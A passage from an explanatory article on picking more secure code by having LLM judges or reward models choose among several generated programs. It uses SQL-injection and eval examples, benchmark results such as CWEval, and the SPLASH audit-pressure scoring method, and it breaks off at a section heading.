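# LLM judges as selectors of safer code

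## How a judge chooses among programs, and when choosing can help

A language model writes a program piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the continuations it rates as likely, so ten identical requests can produce ten different programs. These programs may differ in whether they work and whether they contain a security hole. Without retraining any model, a developer can generate several programs, have a second model, called the judge, rate them, and keep the one with the best rating.

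*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) cites an early test by Pearce and colleagues in which 40% of the programs from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were vulnerable. Models have improved a great deal since, but the result still shows why selection is appealing for security, because the other 60% were not vulnerable and a good selector might have found them. A selector could have helped only on tasks for which Copilot wrote both secure and insecure programs. The 40% figure doesn't show whether there were such tasks, since Copilot may have got some tasks right every time and the others wrong every time.

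A poor result from a judge can therefore have different causes. The programs may hardly differ in security, they may differ in ways the judge cannot detect, or the judge may detect the differences but score on a scale so coarse that good and bad programs tie. The remedy depends on the cause, since improving the judge does not help when the programs are equally secure, and neither does generating more varied programs if they all still receive the same score.

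### Working code and secure code

One task in CodeGuard+, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues built, asks for a web function that takes an email address from a visitor and deletes that address from a database. Two of the ways to write the central line in Python are these:

```python
# Program A: joins the visitor's text into the command
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

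# Program B: a parameterised query
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The two programs behave identically for an ordinary address. But if a visitor submits `x' OR '1'='1`, program A's line becomes a command to delete every row whose email is x or for which 1 equals 1, which is every row in the table. Program B sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database looks for a user with that address and finds none. The fault in A is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types. CodeGuard+ has 91 tasks covering 34 CWE types, and its rule for SQL injection is to "separate untrusted data from instruction".

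A functional test checks whether a program does its job. For the task above, Fu and colleagues create a small test database, call the function, and check that the right address is gone. Programs A and B both pass. The benchmark's designers point out that their functional tests pass any unsafe program that behaves correctly. A security test runs the program and fails if it has a given vulnerability. Here it would submit the malicious text and check that the other rows survive. A static analyser looks for vulnerable patterns without running the code, and would flag A because text from a visitor flows into a database command. A security test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include, while an analyser can miss a flaw that fits none of its patterns and can flag harmless code.

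Secure code is also useless if it doesn't work. Fu and colleagues show an example in which CodeGen, tuned to write secure code with prefix tuning (a light form of training that adds learned values in front of the input), answered a request for a "ping" function with only comments, which have no vulnerabilities but do nothing. The model scored 71.91% on the older security measure, which is the share of distinct, compiling programs that are secure. Only 29.14% of its programs were secure and also passed the functional tests. A judge that scores only security could likewise pick a program that does nothing.

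### From N programs to one

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The generator writes N programs for one task. Together they form the candidate pool.
2. Hard checks, if there are any, remove programs from the pool. A hard check is pass-or-fail: the program compiles or it does not, and it passes the unit tests or it does not.
3. A judge or a reward model scores what is left.
4. The program with the highest score goes to the user. If several share the top score, chance decides among them.

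A judge is a language model that follows written instructions, which can ask for its opinion in several forms. The main judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows the model one response at a time and asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. Another prompt in the paper shows two responses and asks which is better. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) shows the judge all the candidates at once, including when they are competitive-programming solutions, and asks only for the number of the best one. Because this last form produces no scores, it doesn't show how close the choice was.

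A reward model is trained to score answers. It usually learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Training adjusts the model so that it tends to give the marked answer a higher score, and a wider gap between two scores implies a more confident preference. A reward model's scores have many decimal places, while a judge's are often round numbers. Exact ties are therefore rarer with a reward model, but the added decimal places don't make its ordering more accurate.

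Some methods choose among programs without a judge or reward model. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025), in a short survey of methods, describes systems that generate test inputs, run all the programs on them, group the programs by output, and choose from the largest group. This is a sensible way to find working code, but it is weak for security because programs A and B give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and would land in the same group. The method could separate them only if one of the generated inputs happened to be an attack.

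Some evidence suggests that hard checks contribute more than scoring to the improvement from selection. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) combined hard checks with a blend of softer scores, some of them from models, on four kinds of task, including writing code that is both correct and secure. Their ablations showed that the gain came from the hard checks, not from the choice or weighting of the softer scores. Researchers who run tests and then a judge should therefore not credit the judge with the whole improvement.

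Choosing one program for a user in this way is called best-of-N selection. It doesn't change the generator, so the next request starts from the same distribution of programs. The same scores can also be used to build training data, which is called rejection sampling. In *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert describes generating several answers to each of many prompts, scoring them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the generator on the top ones. He describes best-of-N as the same generate-and-score procedure without the fine-tuning. Best-of-N generates N programs for every request, while rejection sampling does the extra generation once, during training, and afterwards generates a single program per request.

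Rejection sampling can also select answers either prompt by prompt or across all prompts, a choice that best-of-N does not have. Lambert works through a grid of rewards for five prompts with four answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five training examples. Taking the five highest rewards in the whole grid gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. On code, the overall ranking would tend to fill the training set with tasks that the generator already handles securely and drop those where it struggles, which is where security training would help most.

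### The spread of the pool sets the ceiling

Suppose all the programs a generator writes work, and 60% of them are secure. It writes six programs for each task (N = 6), and a perfect selector always keeps a secure one if there is one. The 60% rate alone doesn't determine how much safer the selector makes the code, as three imaginary sets of tasks show.

In the first set, each sampled program has an independent 60% chance of being secure on every task. The perfect selector fails only if all six programs in a pool are insecure, which happens with probability 0.4 to the sixth power, or 0.4%, so it picks a secure program 99.6% of the time.

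In the second set, the generator always writes secure code for 60% of the tasks and never does for the other 40%, so each pool of six programs is either all secure or all insecure. A perfect selector therefore picks secure code for 60% of the tasks, the same as a selector choosing at random.

The third set mixes the two patterns. For half the tasks, every program is secure. For 30%, none is, and for the remaining 20%, each program has a 50% chance of being secure. A random pick still gives 50 + 10 = 60%. The perfect selector can improve on this only in the last group, where it finds a secure program unless all six are insecure, which happens in one pool in 64. It therefore reaches 50 + 20 × 63/64 = 69.7%.

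The sets differ in candidate spread, the amount of real variation among the programs in one pool. Variation across tasks does not count. Both sets are 60% secure and 40% insecure overall, but no pool in the second set contains both secure and insecure programs. A selector's choice can change the outcome only in a decisive pool, which has at least one working secure program and at least one working insecure program.

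The same sets can be used to estimate how much an imperfect judge would help. In the third set, 19.4% of pools are decisive, and a random pick is secure in half of those by symmetry. A judge that picks a secure program in 75% of decisive pools would therefore beat random picking by 25% of 19.4, or about 4.8 percentage points.

| Imaginary set (60% of samples secure, N = 6) | Decisive pools | Perfect selector | Its gain over random | Gain of a selector right in 75% of decisive pools |
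|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task 60% secure | 94.9% | 99.6% | 39.6 points | 15.9 points |
| 60% of tasks always secure, 40% never | 0% | 60.0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% always, 30% never, 20% half the time | 19.4% | 69.7% | 9.7 points | 4.8 points |

The mediocre judge in the first set gains more than the flawless one in the third. Sampling more programs would barely help the third set, because six draws already come within a third of a percentage point of the 70% ceiling for unlimited draws. Finding out which of these sets a real generator resembles requires measuring more than its average security rate.

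Headroom is the gap between picking at random and always picking the best program, and recovery is the share of that gap that a selector gains. In the third set, the headroom is 9.7 points and the 75% judge recovers half of it. Reporting both matters because a gain of 4.8 points looks small unless the reader knows that no selector could have gained more than 9.7. In the first set, the same gain would mean that the judge had missed most of an easy improvement.

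Fu and colleagues designed their measures to compare generators, but the measures also fit this purpose. Their secure-pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs is secure and passes the functional tests. To estimate it, they draw n programs, count the number sp that meet both conditions, and compute 1 − C(n − sp, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the k programs meets both conditions. If 2 of 20 samples meet both, a random pick succeeds 10% of the time, while a perfect selector choosing among six of the samples succeeds 52% of the time. So secure-pass@N is the score of a perfect selector choosing among N programs, and subtracting secure-pass@1 from it gives the most a selector can gain over a random pick.

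### When quality comes in degrees

Not every difference between programs is a matter of secure or insecure. A program may pass 70% of a set of security tests, or contain two minor weaknesses where another contains five. For graded quality there is a compact formula:

gain = r × s × m(N)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's score and true quality within a pool, s is the standard deviation of quality within a pool, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gain is the improvement over a random pick.

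If score and quality are jointly normal, a program whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × s × z above average. The judge keeps the program with the highest z, which averages m(N) over N independent draws, so its expected gain is r × s × m(N). A perfect judge has r = 1 and gains s × m(N), so recovery equals r under these assumptions. Landesberg derives the case s = 1. His own judge did somewhat worse than its correlation implied, largely because its scores tied so often.

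*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of the integral for m(N). For the maximum, it reduces to N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. A table from the University of Washington lists 1.03 for four draws, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Going from four programs to sixteen quadruples the cost and raises the gain by about 70%.

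The gain from choosing rises in proportion to the spread in quality within a pool, with no diminishing return. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, a weak judge with r = 0.3 choosing from pools of eight programs gains 0.3 × 2 × 1.42 = 0.9 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most experiments. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the same judge gains 6.4 points. Even a perfect judge would gain only 2.8 points from the less varied pools, less than half of what the weak judge gains from the more varied ones.

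Plant breeders have long used the same product. *In pursuit of a better world*, a review of crop improvement, presents their "breeder's equation", which multiplies the intensity of selection by its accuracy and by the genetic standard deviation of the trait, then divides by the length of a generation. The review also warns that traits can be negatively correlated, so that selecting for one worsens another. This applies to code too. If the more secure programs in a pool are also more likely to break, a judge that selects only for security will choose safer programs that work less often.

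*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides one check on the formula, from an experiment in which judges picked among answers to open-ended questions. The chosen answers beat a single response by 7.8 points with 4 candidates and by 17.2 points with 40, a ratio of 2.2. The formula predicts a ratio of 2.1, which is m(40), about 2.16, divided by m(4). The agreement is close for such a simple model, but the tasks were not code and two data points are a weak test.

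A second, more theoretical piece of support comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which models the true quality of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. It proves that no selection rule can gain more than s × √(2K), where K measures how far the rule's choices depart from the generator's unaided output. The limit is therefore proportional to s for every rule. Choosing one program out of N can make no program more than N times as likely as before, so K cannot exceed the natural logarithm of N. For eight programs, the limit is about 2.04 standard deviations, while a perfect best-of-8 selector gains 1.42. In the paper's experiments, the resulting law accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in performance. The prompts were a mixture of chat, mathematics and code, and a large reward model stood in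 for true quality, so the result applies more to graded preference than to vulnerabilities.

The formula overestimates the gain when security is strictly pass-or-fail. In the first imaginary set, the standard deviation within a task is 49 points and m(6) is 1.27, which would give a perfect judge a gain of 62 points. The true gain is 39.6 points, because nothing can be more than 100% secure. Counting decisive pools works better in this case. The other assumptions can fail too. If the generator repeats itself, eight programs may amount to only three or four independent draws. A judge may also spot very bad code easily but be unable to rank the decent programs, which are the candidates for first place, and a single correlation would not reveal this.

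Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The perfect choice has quality 0.90 and a random one averages about 0.74, so the headroom is 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same top mark has a score spread of zero and gains nothing over a random choice. If the best candidate is removed, the headroom falls to 0.01, and the judge's identical marks are close to the truth.

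### What to compare the chosen program with

Experimenters can measure the gain from selection against several baselines. The first sample is the natural baseline for a user, who would otherwise have generated only one program. A random pick from the pool has the same expected quality if all the programs come from the same settings, and averaging over the whole pool gives a less noisy estimate of that quality. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the average over N responses stayed close to the single-response result as N grew, as expected.

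Functional tests can raise the share of secure, working programs without a judge. Suppose that on every task half of a generator's programs pass the tests, and that 60% of those that pass are secure. A program picked at random is then secure and working 30% of the time. Running the tests on a pool of six and picking at random among those that pass raises this to about 59%. If a judge then raises it to 62%, its makers could report a gain of 32 points over the first sample, though the judge added only 3. A judge that chooses after the tests should therefore be compared with a random pick among the programs that pass. Fu and colleagues also have a measure for this, secure@1<sub>pass</sub>, the chance that an arbitrary program that passes the tests is secure. They score it as zero on tasks where nothing passes.

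Removing duplicates also changes the baseline. Fu and colleagues describe a generator that writes nine copies of one vulnerable program and one secure program. A random pick from these ten is secure 10% of the time. Once the duplicates are removed, a random pick from the remaining two is secure 50% of the time. A selector that works on the reduced pool therefore starts with a 40-point advantage that doesn't come from its judgement.

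Another baseline is the program to which the generator assigns the highest probability. Beam search approximates it by keeping the few most probable partial programs at each step and returning the most probable complete one. This baseline is hard to beat if the most likely program is better than an average sample, because sampling widely enough to get varied candidates can lower their average quality, and a judge may only make up for that loss. The baseline can also be weak, since Fu and colleagues found that classic beam search often led to incorrect or vulnerable code. The sampling method clearly matters even without a selector. The prefix-tuned model produced secure, working code 29.14% of the time under one standard method and 36.3% under another.

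Lambert recommends the same practice for training. His suggested experiments, on school mathematics problems, pair each run on reward-selected answers with a run on randomly selected ones. If the first does not beat the second, he writes, either the reward model or the sampled answers are not giving a useful signal. The random control does not distinguish these two causes, but scoring a perfect selector on the same pools does. If the perfect selector also scores close to the random pick, the candidates hardly differ, and if it scores far higher, the reward model missed differences between them.

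## The reported failure: scores too close together to change the choice

Ramesh and Huang, who found that most of the gain from selection came from hard checks, also tested whether softer scores could add to it. They had a language model decide, task by task, how much each score should count, and found that this did no better than counting all the scores equally. Their explanation is that the programs left after the hard checks had scores so close together that changing the weights rarely changed the choice. The failure was limited to this weighting, and selection as a whole still produced safer code.

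### Vetoes first, then a weighted score

The generator writes eight programs for each task. A program stays in the pool only if it parses as valid Python, imports without an error, and returns without an error when called once with sample arguments. None of these hard checks looks for a vulnerability. If no program survives, the selector returns nothing.

The survivors then receive scores on up to nine softer factors. Tools compute six of them:

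- the share of functional tests passed
- the share of security tests passed
- warnings from Bandit, a static analyser for Python, weighted by severity
- matches with text patterns typical of the weakness in question
- the program's complexity, with simpler programs scoring higher
- the number of defensive habits, such as validating input

Judges supply the other three scores, each a whole number from 0 to 10. One judge rates code quality, another rates whether the program avoids the vulnerability the task is about, and the third rates function and security together by a stricter standard. Fixed formulas convert every result to a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

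A configuring model chooses which factors to use and how much each counts. It reads the task description and the CWE number of the weakness being tested, but never sees the programs. The combined score of a program a is

S(a) = Σ w × log p(a) + Σ λ × log c(a)

Here p is an ordinary factor, such as the functional pass rate or the code-quality rating, and c is one of five safety-critical factors: the security tests, Bandit, the text patterns and the two judges that consider security. The configuring model sets each w between 0.5 and 2 and each λ between 0.5 and 3. A factor at its maximum of 1 contributes nothing, and lower values subtract from the score. The two pass rates have a floor of 0.001, so a program that fails every test loses 6.9 times the weight. Ramesh and Huang print a minus sign before the second sum, but that would reward violations, because the logarithm of a number below 1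 is negative. Their text describes a penalty, which requires the plus sign.

### Results on CWEval

The programs came from *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five programming languages. Each task asks for one function and describes what it should do without mentioning security. Each task also has functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions, including one that passes every test and one that works but fails a security test. Since every task has both a secure and an insecure working answer, a decisive pool is always possible, though a given generator may never produce one.

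CWEval's security tests check, for example, how long a program takes on a hostile input or whether it alters data it should leave alone. Static analysis would probably have missed more weaknesses than these tests did. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of Copilot's programs in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%.

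Peng and colleagues also used the CWEval benchmark to test a version of CodeLlama-7B trained with SafeCoder, a security training method that had appeared to make the model safer without reducing how well its code worked. After the training, 7.4% of its programs were both working and secure, down from 13.8%. The earlier evaluation missed this loss because it tested function and security on separate tasks.

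Ramesh and Huang used CWEval's 25 Python tasks, which span 19 CWE families. Their four generators were open code models with 22 to 33 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single Apple computer. The main outcome is a joint score, the product of each task's function and safety scores, averaged over tasks.

For two baselines, the paper reports only how their joint scores rank against those of other methods, so the table gives the bounds implied by that ranking. For every generator, picking at random from the programs that passed the hard checks did better than picking the generator's most confident program, but worse than the full selector. The judge-only method skipped the hard checks and picked the program with the highest judge score.

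| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Codestral-22B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample: function | 0.933 | 0.720 | 0.903 | 0.743 |
| First sample: safety | 0.800 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| First sample: joint | 0.762 | 0.630 | 0.662 | 0.529 |
| Generator's most confident program: joint | 0.737 | 0.680 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| Random survivor: joint | 0.737 to 0.775 | 0.680 to 0.750 | 0.626 to 0.757 | 0.465 to 0.639 |
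| Judge only: joint | below 0.775 | below 0.750 | below 0.757 | 0.639 or more |
| Full selector: function | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.960 | 0.843 |
| Full selector: safety | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Full selector: joint | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.757 | 0.639 |
| Equal weights: joint | 0.785 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.652 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes: joint | 0.782 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.679 |
| Tasks with no program returned | at most 2 | 4 | at most 1 | 3 |

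The full selector beat the first sample on all four generators, by 0.085 on average. It gained least on Qwen2.5-Coder, whose first sample was the best of the four. Safety rose by 0.28 on Qwen3-Coder, 0.23 on DeepSeek-Coder, 0.09 on Codestral and 0.04 on Qwen2.5-Coder. The gains tend to be larger where the first sample was less safe, although DeepSeek-Coder started lower than Qwen3-Coder and gained less.

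Part of Qwen3-Coder's 0.28 rise in safety comes from abstentions rather than from choosing safer programs. Ramesh and Huang count an abstention as fully safe and completely non-functional. The selector returned nothing for four of Qwen3-Coder's 25 tasks, which account for 0.16 of its final safety score of 0.94. If abstentions counted as unsafe, the rise would be 0.12, and DeepSeek-Coder's would fall from 0.23 to 0.11. The joint score isn't inflated in this way, because an abstention gets zero.

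Part of the remaining rise probably comes from removing broken code. A program that cannot be imported cannot pass a security test that has to run it, so the hard checks can raise measured safety without detecting any vulnerabilities.

Abstention also explains why the judge-only method did at least as well as the full selector on DeepSeek-Coder. The judge-only method always returned a program, while the full selector abstained on three tasks. On Qwen3-Coder, the full selector abstained on four tasks, and a round of repair was added. The generator received a summary of the failed checks and wrote a revision, which the selector kept only if it scored higher. Repair produced working programs for three of the four tasks, each time by fixing a missing import, and the joint score rose from 0.750 to 0.850. Another three revisions scored higher than the programs they replaced but did no better on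 the tests, so a higher score did not always mean a better program.

### The weights made almost no difference

Each of the 25 tasks is worth 0.04 on the joint score. Equal weights scored higher than the configuring model's weights on three generators and lower on Qwen3-Coder, always by less than half a task. The generator's own choice of weights also scored higher than the configuring model's on three generators, by about one and a half tasks at most.

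Ramesh and Huang also fitted one set of weights to the true outcomes, testing it on each task after fitting it to the other 24. These weights matched or beat the configuring model everywhere, but by only 0.021 on average. The fit put nearly all the weight on the two test pass rates and gave the judges weights near or below zero. The judges may still have been right about the programs, since a judge that agreed perfectly with the tests would also add nothing to them.

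Their explanation is that "soft-factor scores cluster tightly enough that re-weighting rarely flips the top pick". They don't report how widely the scores varied within a pool or how often programs tied, so the explanation is an inference from the similar results.

Closeness alone also can't explain why the weights had no effect. Suppose program A is ahead of program B on one ordinary factor and behind on another. Equal weights favour whichever program has the larger lead, measured in logarithms. Weights between 0.5 and 2 can reverse that choice only if the larger lead is less than four times the smaller one. If both leads shrink to a hundredth of their size, their ratio stays the same, so the same weights still reverse the choice. *SPLASH* (2026) proves that a pick depends only on the order of scores within a task, so the top score wins however small its margin.

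Weights stop mattering when programs tie on most factors, when the factors agree, or when one factor outweighs the rest. Ties seem likely here. The table of text patterns covers the weaknesses in only 11 of the 25 tasks and gives every program the same score on the others. The judges have only eleven possible ratings, and several survivors may pass every test. But a large difference on one factor can also keep the weights from changing the choice. If one program passes all the functional tests and another fails them all, the gap is 6.9, and a code-quality judge would have to rate the failing program much higher to overcome it, even with the most favourable weights. An experiment that only compares final results under different weights can't show whether ties or a large difference kept the choice the same.

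In some other experiments, the softer scores clearly did change the choice, and for the worse on balance. On 150 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the programs chosen by test pass rate alone passed 67.6% of hidden tests with Qwen2.5-Coder and 60.1% with Codestral. Adding complexity, defensive habits and a judge's quality rating to the score, with weights set by the configuring model, lowered these figures to 65.6% and 58.7%.

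LiveCodeBench is also the stronger test of the weights, because one problem changes the score by only 0.007. The configuring model beat equal weights there by 0.013 and 0.019, or two to three problems, which Ramesh and Huang treat as noise. On questions answered from documents, it tied with equal weights for two generators and lost for two, and on robot plans it tied for all four. The same null result across four kinds of task is stronger evidence than the CWEval result alone.

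CWEval has only 25 tasks, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. Even if changing the weights altered the outcome on none of them, the true rate of altered outcomes could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. Running four generators helps less than it seems to, because all four worked on the same 25 tasks. The gain over the first sample also rests on few tasks. It appeared on all four generators, but the largest gain, on Qwen3-Coder, was only three tasks.

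### Did the surviving programs differ in security?

Similar scores don't prove that programs are similar. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) gives an example from code correctness. Most of a trained model's answers became invalid code between two runs, yet the judge's score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The score measured how often the judge approved at least one of 32 answers, which makes it slow to fall, but the judge also made plain mistakes, giving more than half of its approvals to code that could not run.

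That explanation fits Ramesh and Huang's selector poorly, because the selector didn't have to rely on judges to find vulnerabilities. Its factors included the pass rate on CWEval's security tests, and the outcome measure also uses CWEval's security tests. Ramesh and Huang don't mention dividing the tests between the two uses. If both used the same tests, the selector already had the results used to evaluate its choices, and it could choose an insecure program over an equally functional secure one only if other factors outweighed those results. Because the selector used security tests, the experiment is also a poor guide to how well a judge would do without them.

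One ablation suggests that the candidates differed little in security. Setting every λ to zero removes all five safety-critical factors from the formula, including the security tests, yet the joint score stayed exactly the same on all four generators. If the choice among candidates had mattered in many pools, removing the security tests should have lowered that score. The remaining factors may have happened to select equally good programs, for instance because secure programs also tended to validate their input, but small differences in security are the simpler explanation.

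The full selector beat a random survivor on every generator, so the survivors must have differed in some way. The advantage was at most 0.04 on Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.07 on Qwen3-Coder, 0.13 on Codestral and 0.17 on DeepSeek-Coder. But the hard checks call each function only once, so many survivors could still fail the functional tests. The selector may have gained its advantage by picking working programs rather than secure ones, from pools that varied in function but hardly at all in security.

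Peng and colleagues' results for nine other models allow a rough estimate of how much a selector could have gained. A single program from GPT-4o is both working and secure 50.2% of the time, and a perfect selector choosing among ten would reach 65.3%. Part of that gain comes from finding a program that works at all, since the chance of having one rises from 80.8% with one program to 90.7% with ten. If the extra working programs were secure as often as the others, choosing on function alone would reach about 56%. That leaves 9 points for choosing the secure program among those that work. The same calculation gives between 5 and 9 points for each of the nine models. On 25 tasks, this is one or two tasks per generator, too few to show whether one set of weights beats another. Ramesh and Huang used other models, pools of eight and only Python, so the estimate indicates only the likely scale.

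On some CWEval tasks, a selector has almost no secure programs to choose from. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the benchmark on 32 models, taking 100 samples per task, and found that for two weaknesses, nearly all working programs from nearly every model were insecure. One is log injection, in which a program copies a visitor's text into a log without removing line breaks, so the visitor can forge log entries. A pool of eight working programs for either weakness will almost never be decisive.

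Their results also show that candidate spread can shrink while average security stays the same. They measured how often a set of samples contains a working program but no secure one. Between the large Qwen 3 model and its successor specialised for code, this rate rose by half a percentage point for single samples, which was not statistically significant, and by 7.4 points for sets of fifty. The newer model's single attempts looked about as safe as before, but on more tasks a selector had no secure program to choose, even from fifty attempts.

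Ramesh and Huang acknowledge that their framework does not measure the diversity of its pools, and they recommend checking that diversity before drawing conclusions about the gain from selection. In their robot experiment, one generator wrote identical plans in 13 of 15 scenes, and every selection method tied. In the code experiment, they had the true result for each surviving program because they needed it to fit their weights. Using those results to count the decisive pools would show directly how often a safer choice was available.

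## How often a model's own programs differ in security

Rahman, Akil and colleagues made such a count in *SPLASH*, on a much larger set of tasks. They gathered 899 tasks that have both functional and security tests: 819 Python tasks from the SecCodePLT benchmark, 64 tasks in Python, C and C++ from the CWEval benchmark, and 16 of their own for weaknesses that get little coverage in the two benchmarks. The prompts never name a weakness or a particular security requirement. For example, a model asked to hash a password may use plain SHA-256, which returns a correct hash but gives any two users with the same password the same hash. A security test for this flaw hashes one password twice and fails the program if the results match.

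Twelve models wrote nearly all the programs: eleven open ones with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini. Each answered every task six times, three at temperature 0.2 and three at 0.8 (a higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely continuations more often). Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered only the 80 tasks from CWEval and the authors' own set. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test.

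### Insecure programs usually have insecure siblings

Between 24% and 60% of the open models' working programs were insecure, depending on the model, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1-mini. The share was 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6% for Claude Opus 5, though these two figures are rough because they come from only 80 tasks. On the same tasks, about a third of the working solutions from two coding agents built on small open models were insecure.

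Two programs are siblings if the same model wrote them for the same task at the same temperature, and each program has at most two siblings. Of the insecure working programs, 86% had only insecure siblings. If every working program had an independent 37% chance of being insecure, two siblings would both be insecure only 14% of the time. The real programs are therefore much more like the imaginary set in which some tasks always come out secure and others never do.

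The 86% figure makes mixed pools look rarer than they are because it counts programs, not pools. For example, one pool might have three insecure programs and another might have one insecure program and two secure ones. Three of the four insecure programs are then in a pool with no secure programs, but half the pools are mixed.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, and the model that wrote the program explains 6%. The rest includes differences among one model's samples, but also cases where one model reliably gets a task right and another reliably gets it wrong. Those cases don't help a selector that works with a single model. Some of the task effect comes from the tests. For CWE-770, which concerns programs that use memory or other resources without a limit, 98% of the tasks test a limit that the prompt never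 states. A model that never applies that limit will fail in every sample.

The task matters for stronger models too. On 252 of the 450 tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), none of six frontier models produced a secure solution. All six produced one on only 19 tasks.

Samples repeat a flaw partly because models often give it a high probability. If a model gives the unsalted hash a 99% probability, all six samples will contain it 94% of the time. Rahman and colleagues prove more generally that the information a stretch of code carries about the program's security cannot exceed the model's total uncertainty while writing that stretch. The limit applies to anything computed from the generator's probabilities, but not to a second model that reads the finished program.

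### How much five samples offer

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) provides an independent check, including on a recent frontier model. Al Mamun and Uddin ran all 119 CWEval tasks with five samples each. The table shows results for their plain prompt, which gives no security advice. The last two columns are differences calculated from their figures.

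| Generator | One program: working and secure | Perfect pick of five | Headroom | One program: working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9% | 63.9% | 14.0 points | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 22.0 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6% | 65.5% | 16.9 points | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 64.7% | 10.1 points | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 6.2 points | 3.5% |

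The four open models write working but insecure programs at almost the same rate, yet a perfect selector would gain more than twice as much on GPT-OSS as on Qwen3-Coder. In one task, Qwen3-Coder has to store a visitor's text in the header of a web response. All five of its programs leave line breaks in the text, which lets an attacker add their own header lines.

These headrooms include the benefit of replacing programs that don't work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only 3.5% of single programs work but are insecure, so replacing them with secure ones can account for at most 3.5 of the 6.2 points of headroom. At least 2.7 points come from replacing broken programs.

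Functional correctness is an even bigger obstacle in *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark on which three models wrote five programs per task. Depending on the model, none of the five programs was both correct and secure for 76% to 91% of tasks. GPT-5, one of the three, wrote a functionally correct program in five attempts for only 44.6% of tasks, so for most tasks there was no working program to choose.

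### Scoring a program by how it would be edited

*SPLASH* is also the name of a selection method. It compares how likely a second model, the auditor, is to reproduce the program under two different instructions, rather than asking it for a rating.

1. The method blanks out the comments, so that a line such as "prevent path traversal" cannot persuade the auditor that the code is safe.
2. The auditor receives the task and the program with an instruction to review it for vulnerabilities as an attacker would, and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
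3. The auditor writes nothing. The method supplies the original program as its reply and records the probability the auditor gives each token, the short piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. This is called teacher forcing.
4. The method repeats the measurement with an instruction to review readability and style.
5. For each token t, it subtracts the two log-probabilities:

d(t) = log p(t | style review) − log p(t | security review)

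6. It sets negative differences to zero and adds up the rest within each statement s. The result is the statement's audit pressure:

AP(s) = Σ max(d(t), 0)

7. A program's score is the highest audit pressure of any of its statements, and the selector keeps the program with the lowest score.

The style review corrects for tokens that are hard to predict under any instruction. An odd variable name, for example, gets a low probability in both reviews, so the subtraction mostly cancels its effect.

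In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a calculator that passes the user's text to `eval`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. The program passes its unit tests, but an attacker can submit a command instead of a sum. Under the style review, the auditor assigned a probability of 51% to the program's own token after `eval`. Under the security review, it assigned less than 1% to that token and 74% to a continuation that would parse the text safely first. The token's log probability was therefore lower under the security review by at least ln(0.51/0.01) = 3.9. The probability of `return` on the same line fell from 2% to below 1%, which adds at least 0.7 and brings the line's audit pressure to at least 4.6.

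The pressure score (AP) can be converted to a probability if we assume that the security reviewer makes every edit the style reviewer would make, and separately may start a security fix at any token. The probability that the security fix begins in a given statement, if it has not begun earlier, is then 1 − e^(−AP), so a pressure of 4.6 corresponds to 99%. The assumption cannot hold exactly, because it rules out the negative differences that the method has to set to zero. The 99% would also be the chance that this reviewer starts a fix in the statement, which is different from the chance that the statement is vulnerable.

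The auditor's low probabilities also show where code is missing. If a security check is missing before a line, the security review assigns a low probability to that line because the check should have come first.

Scoring a program by its highest-scoring statement, rather than by the total, avoids penalising long programs. Suppose one program has an `eval` line that scores 4.6 and four other lines that score 0.1 each, for a total of 5.0. A safer program has 20 lines that score 0.3 each, for a total of 6.0. Picking the program with the lower total would select the one with `eval`, while picking the lower maximum selects the safer one, whose maximum is 0.3 rather than 4.6. This matters because secure programs are often longer, with more checks and error handling.

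### Which selectors found the secure program

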